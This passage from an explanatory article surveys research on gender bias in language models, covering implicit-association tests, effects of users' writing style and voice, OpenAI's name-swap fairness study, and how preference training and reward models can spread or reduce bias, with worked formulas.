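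Their bias score is less reliable than these individual results. It is one minus the p-value, which assumes that an unbiased model would have a p-value near 1. But if two groups truly don't differ, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so an unbiased model's score would average about 0.5 and vary widely by chance. Some of the remedies' apparent successes and failures may be due to chance alone.

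The instruction also doesn't define fairness. A model that favours women when hiring and men when setting pay would have to correct the two biases in opposite directions. Each question came in a new conversation, so the model had no record of the salary it had offered the same candidate under another name.

### Associations that explicit tests miss

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, preprint 2024, published in PNAS in 2025) compared direct and indirect tests of bias. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of BBQ questions that didn't contain the answer. It also showed little bias on two other standard tests.

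Their indirect test imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories and psychologists measure how quickly they do it. A model receives a mixed list of words and has to write one of two names or group labels after each. The bias score is:

bias = (share of the woman's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the man's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

In a typical reply, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and two of seven sciences, and "boy" to the rest. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

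Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found matching associations for 19 of them. Larger models tended to have stronger associations. All eight models associated science with boys more than with girls.

The format may explain some of this. A model that has to write "girl" or "boy" after "physics" has no neutral option, and it may produce the stereotyped pairing because the task seems to call for one. The researchers therefore also tested models on decisions. In one test, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models again favoured stereotyped choices, though less strongly than in the word test. These decisions also require the model to treat two people differently, which makes bias easier to detect but doesn't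 show how often it would affect an ordinary request.

Newer models have similar gaps. In 2026, *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* tested ten models by asking them to imagine who had written a childish sentence, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure. This is a new form of the AS task, because the model has to guess the writer's gender from the text. GPT-5.5 chose the stereotypical gender about nine times in ten for both girls' and boys' sentences. The study counts this as no significant bias because it looks for a difference between the two rates, so a model that followed every stereotype would also pass if it did so equally for girls and boys.

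The gap is larger in the study's seven-point ratings of abuse committed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 when the victim was a woman and 6.10 when the victim was a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 and 7.00. The inconsistency would be obvious to anyone who saw the two questions side by side, but each was asked in a separate chat. An assistant that sees one conversation at a time can't compare its reply with the one it would have given about someone else, which also makes distributional bias hard for it to correct.

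### How users write

The user's gender is the speaker's gender (AS) in the user's message and the addressee's gender (TO) in the assistant's reply. If the message contains hints about the user's gender, the reply may change even when nobody mentions gender.

To test this, Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, collected 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One had features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and expressive adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct. Human judges found that 95% of a sample of rewrites still asked for the same task.

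Four models then answered both versions. Requests in the style associated with women generally led to simpler, less formal text with shorter words. The effect was clearest for emails, weaker for job applications and weakest for the 27 resignation letters. The replies did not differ in politeness, although one set of requests contained at least seven times as many polite expressions as the other. The complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, so the models weren't simply copying the user's style.

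The researchers also told the models to sign the text with a common woman's or man's name, which had virtually no effect. In a small Llama model, a probe identified the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. But GPT-4 had written both styles by following fixed rules, so they were probably much easier to tell apart than the writing of real women and men.

A simpler email isn't necessarily worse, and many readers would prefer it. Some of the difference may come from what the request implied. One rewrite proposed writing an email "together", and the reply opened with a friendly offer of help before the draft. The study included no users whose gender was known, so its results apply to anyone who writes in these styles. Ordinary requests contain far fewer of these features. In the source data, hedges appeared in about 5% of full-sentence requests and tag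 questions in fewer than 1%.

Most remedies target names and pronouns. Name scrambling, for example, worked well on BlenderBot but would not affect a difference that depends on the word "maybe". Van Koevering and Field also tried changing the style directly inside the Llama model, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of settings. They suggest training models to write for the document's reader instead of responding to the style of the request.

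### How users sound

Voice assistants receive clues to gender that a typed message doesn't contain. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) played eight voice models recordings of women and men saying the same sentences. They asked each model to choose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", better described the speaker.

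Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias. Its odds of choosing the stereotypically male occupation were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's (a log odds ratio of 0.63). When it received the same words as text with a gendered name, the odds were about 1.3 times as high for a man's name as for a woman's. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

The models that were better at identifying a speaker's gender also tended to stereotype more. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it correctly 99% of the time, while models that did little better than guessing had almost no bias. The comparison covers only seven models, because GPT-4o Audio declined to identify the speaker's gender. That is too few to prove that better recognition causes more stereotyping. The comparison also measures how well models recognise gender, which is different from recognising bias.

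### OpenAI's comparison of replies to different names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, is the most extensive test of how an assistant treats its users. It used about 1.1 million real requests to ChatGPT. Six models answered requests as if the user had a different name, which the models received through ChatGPT's stored memories or the user's profile.

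Researchers gave GPT-4o two replies to the same request and asked whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. At first they told it which reply had gone to which gender, and it called almost any difference harmful, often even after they swapped the genders. Hiding the genders reduced the problem. This is direct evidence that a model's judgement of bias can depend heavily on how the question is presented.

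Replies also vary by chance, so the researchers subtracted stereotypes that ran the opposite way:

net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair fits the reverse)

One request was for projects in "ECE", which can refer to education or engineering. Suppose women get education projects 60% of the time and men 50%. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman gets education and the man engineering with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and the reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The net rate is 10%, which equals the difference between 60% and 50%. If both got education projects half the time, the net rate would be zero.

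Across random requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in reply quality.

To check the judge, they asked people to rate 50 pairs of replies. For gender stereotypes, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.85, so the agreement was not limited to OpenAI's own model, but the small Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.26. GPT-4o was less reliable on subtler differences. It rated the reply to the user with a woman's name as simpler in 52.1% of pairs, but its simplicity ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's.

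Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after the last stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning. Stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. The judge measured this change but didn't cause it, and the comparison can't show which part of that stage was responsible.

OpenAI still listed such an evaluation for GPT-5.6 in 2026. Because the test changes only the name, it can't detect different treatment based on writing style, a limitation Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. A model could therefore have a net rate near zero for names and still give simpler drafts to people who hedge.

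### From judgements to changed weights

A judgement can change an assistant permanently if training uses it. Ganguli and colleagues describe one such method, Constitutional AI, in which a model judges whether its own outputs break written principles and then learns to avoid such outputs. Direct preference optimisation also turns judgements into changed weights. For each pair of answers, the strength of its push towards the better one is:

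push = β × σ(−β × m)

Here m is how far the model has moved towards the better answer, measured as the change in ln[P(better) / P(worse)] since training began. As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks who normally cooks at home, and the model answers "women" with 70% probability and "anyone" with 30%. The training data marks "anyone" as the better answer. Let β be 1 and each training step be unrealistically large. At first m is 0 and the push is 0.5, so training raises the internal score for "anyone" by 0.5 and lowers the score for "women" by 0.5. The probability of "anyone" rises to 54%. Now m is 1 and the push is 0.27, and the next step raises the probability to 67%. In a real model, training makes tiny changes to very many weights, which also affect other replies, so what the model learns can spread to questions that weren't in the data.

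Zhang and colleagues used this method to train the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 on GenderAlign. They sorted the dataset's biased answers into stereotypes, discriminatory language, sexism at work or in education, and bias against marginalised genders. The biased answers in the older HH-RLHF data were mostly discriminatory language, while those in GenderAlign were spread more evenly. The researchers believe this balance helped. That is plausible, because a model that learns only to avoid insults may still produce politely worded stereotypes. GPT-3.5 wrote the better answers under instructions to be neutral, so GenderAlign trained Llama 2 to do by default what GPT-3.5 did when instructed.

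Many assistants instead learn from a reward model, which gives each reply a score, r. It learns from pairs that people have compared, by treating the difference in scores as a prediction:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The assistant then learns to write replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of this training is:

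new P(reply) ∝ original P(reply) × e^(r / β)

A small bias in the reward model's scores can produce a large bias in the replies. If the model scores a polite stereotype 0.2 points higher than an equally helpful fair reply, and β is 0.1, the odds of the stereotype increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

The biased answers that HH-RLHF marks as preferred are therefore a concern for reward models too. They make up about 9% of its preferred answers on gender bias. The rejected answer may have been even worse in many of these pairs, but a reward model trained on them could still learn to score some biased replies highly.

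Models can also judge the same content differently depending on gender. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) tested whether six language models could identify false statements, and between 6.5% and 23.6% of their verdicts changed when the speaker's gender did. These models were checking facts, not scoring replies for training, and some of the changes may be random reactions to the new wording, like those Yang and colleagues found with medical questions. Developers can run a similar test on a reward model before using it, by having it score identical replies for women and men and comparing the gap in scores with the change caused by a harmless rewording.
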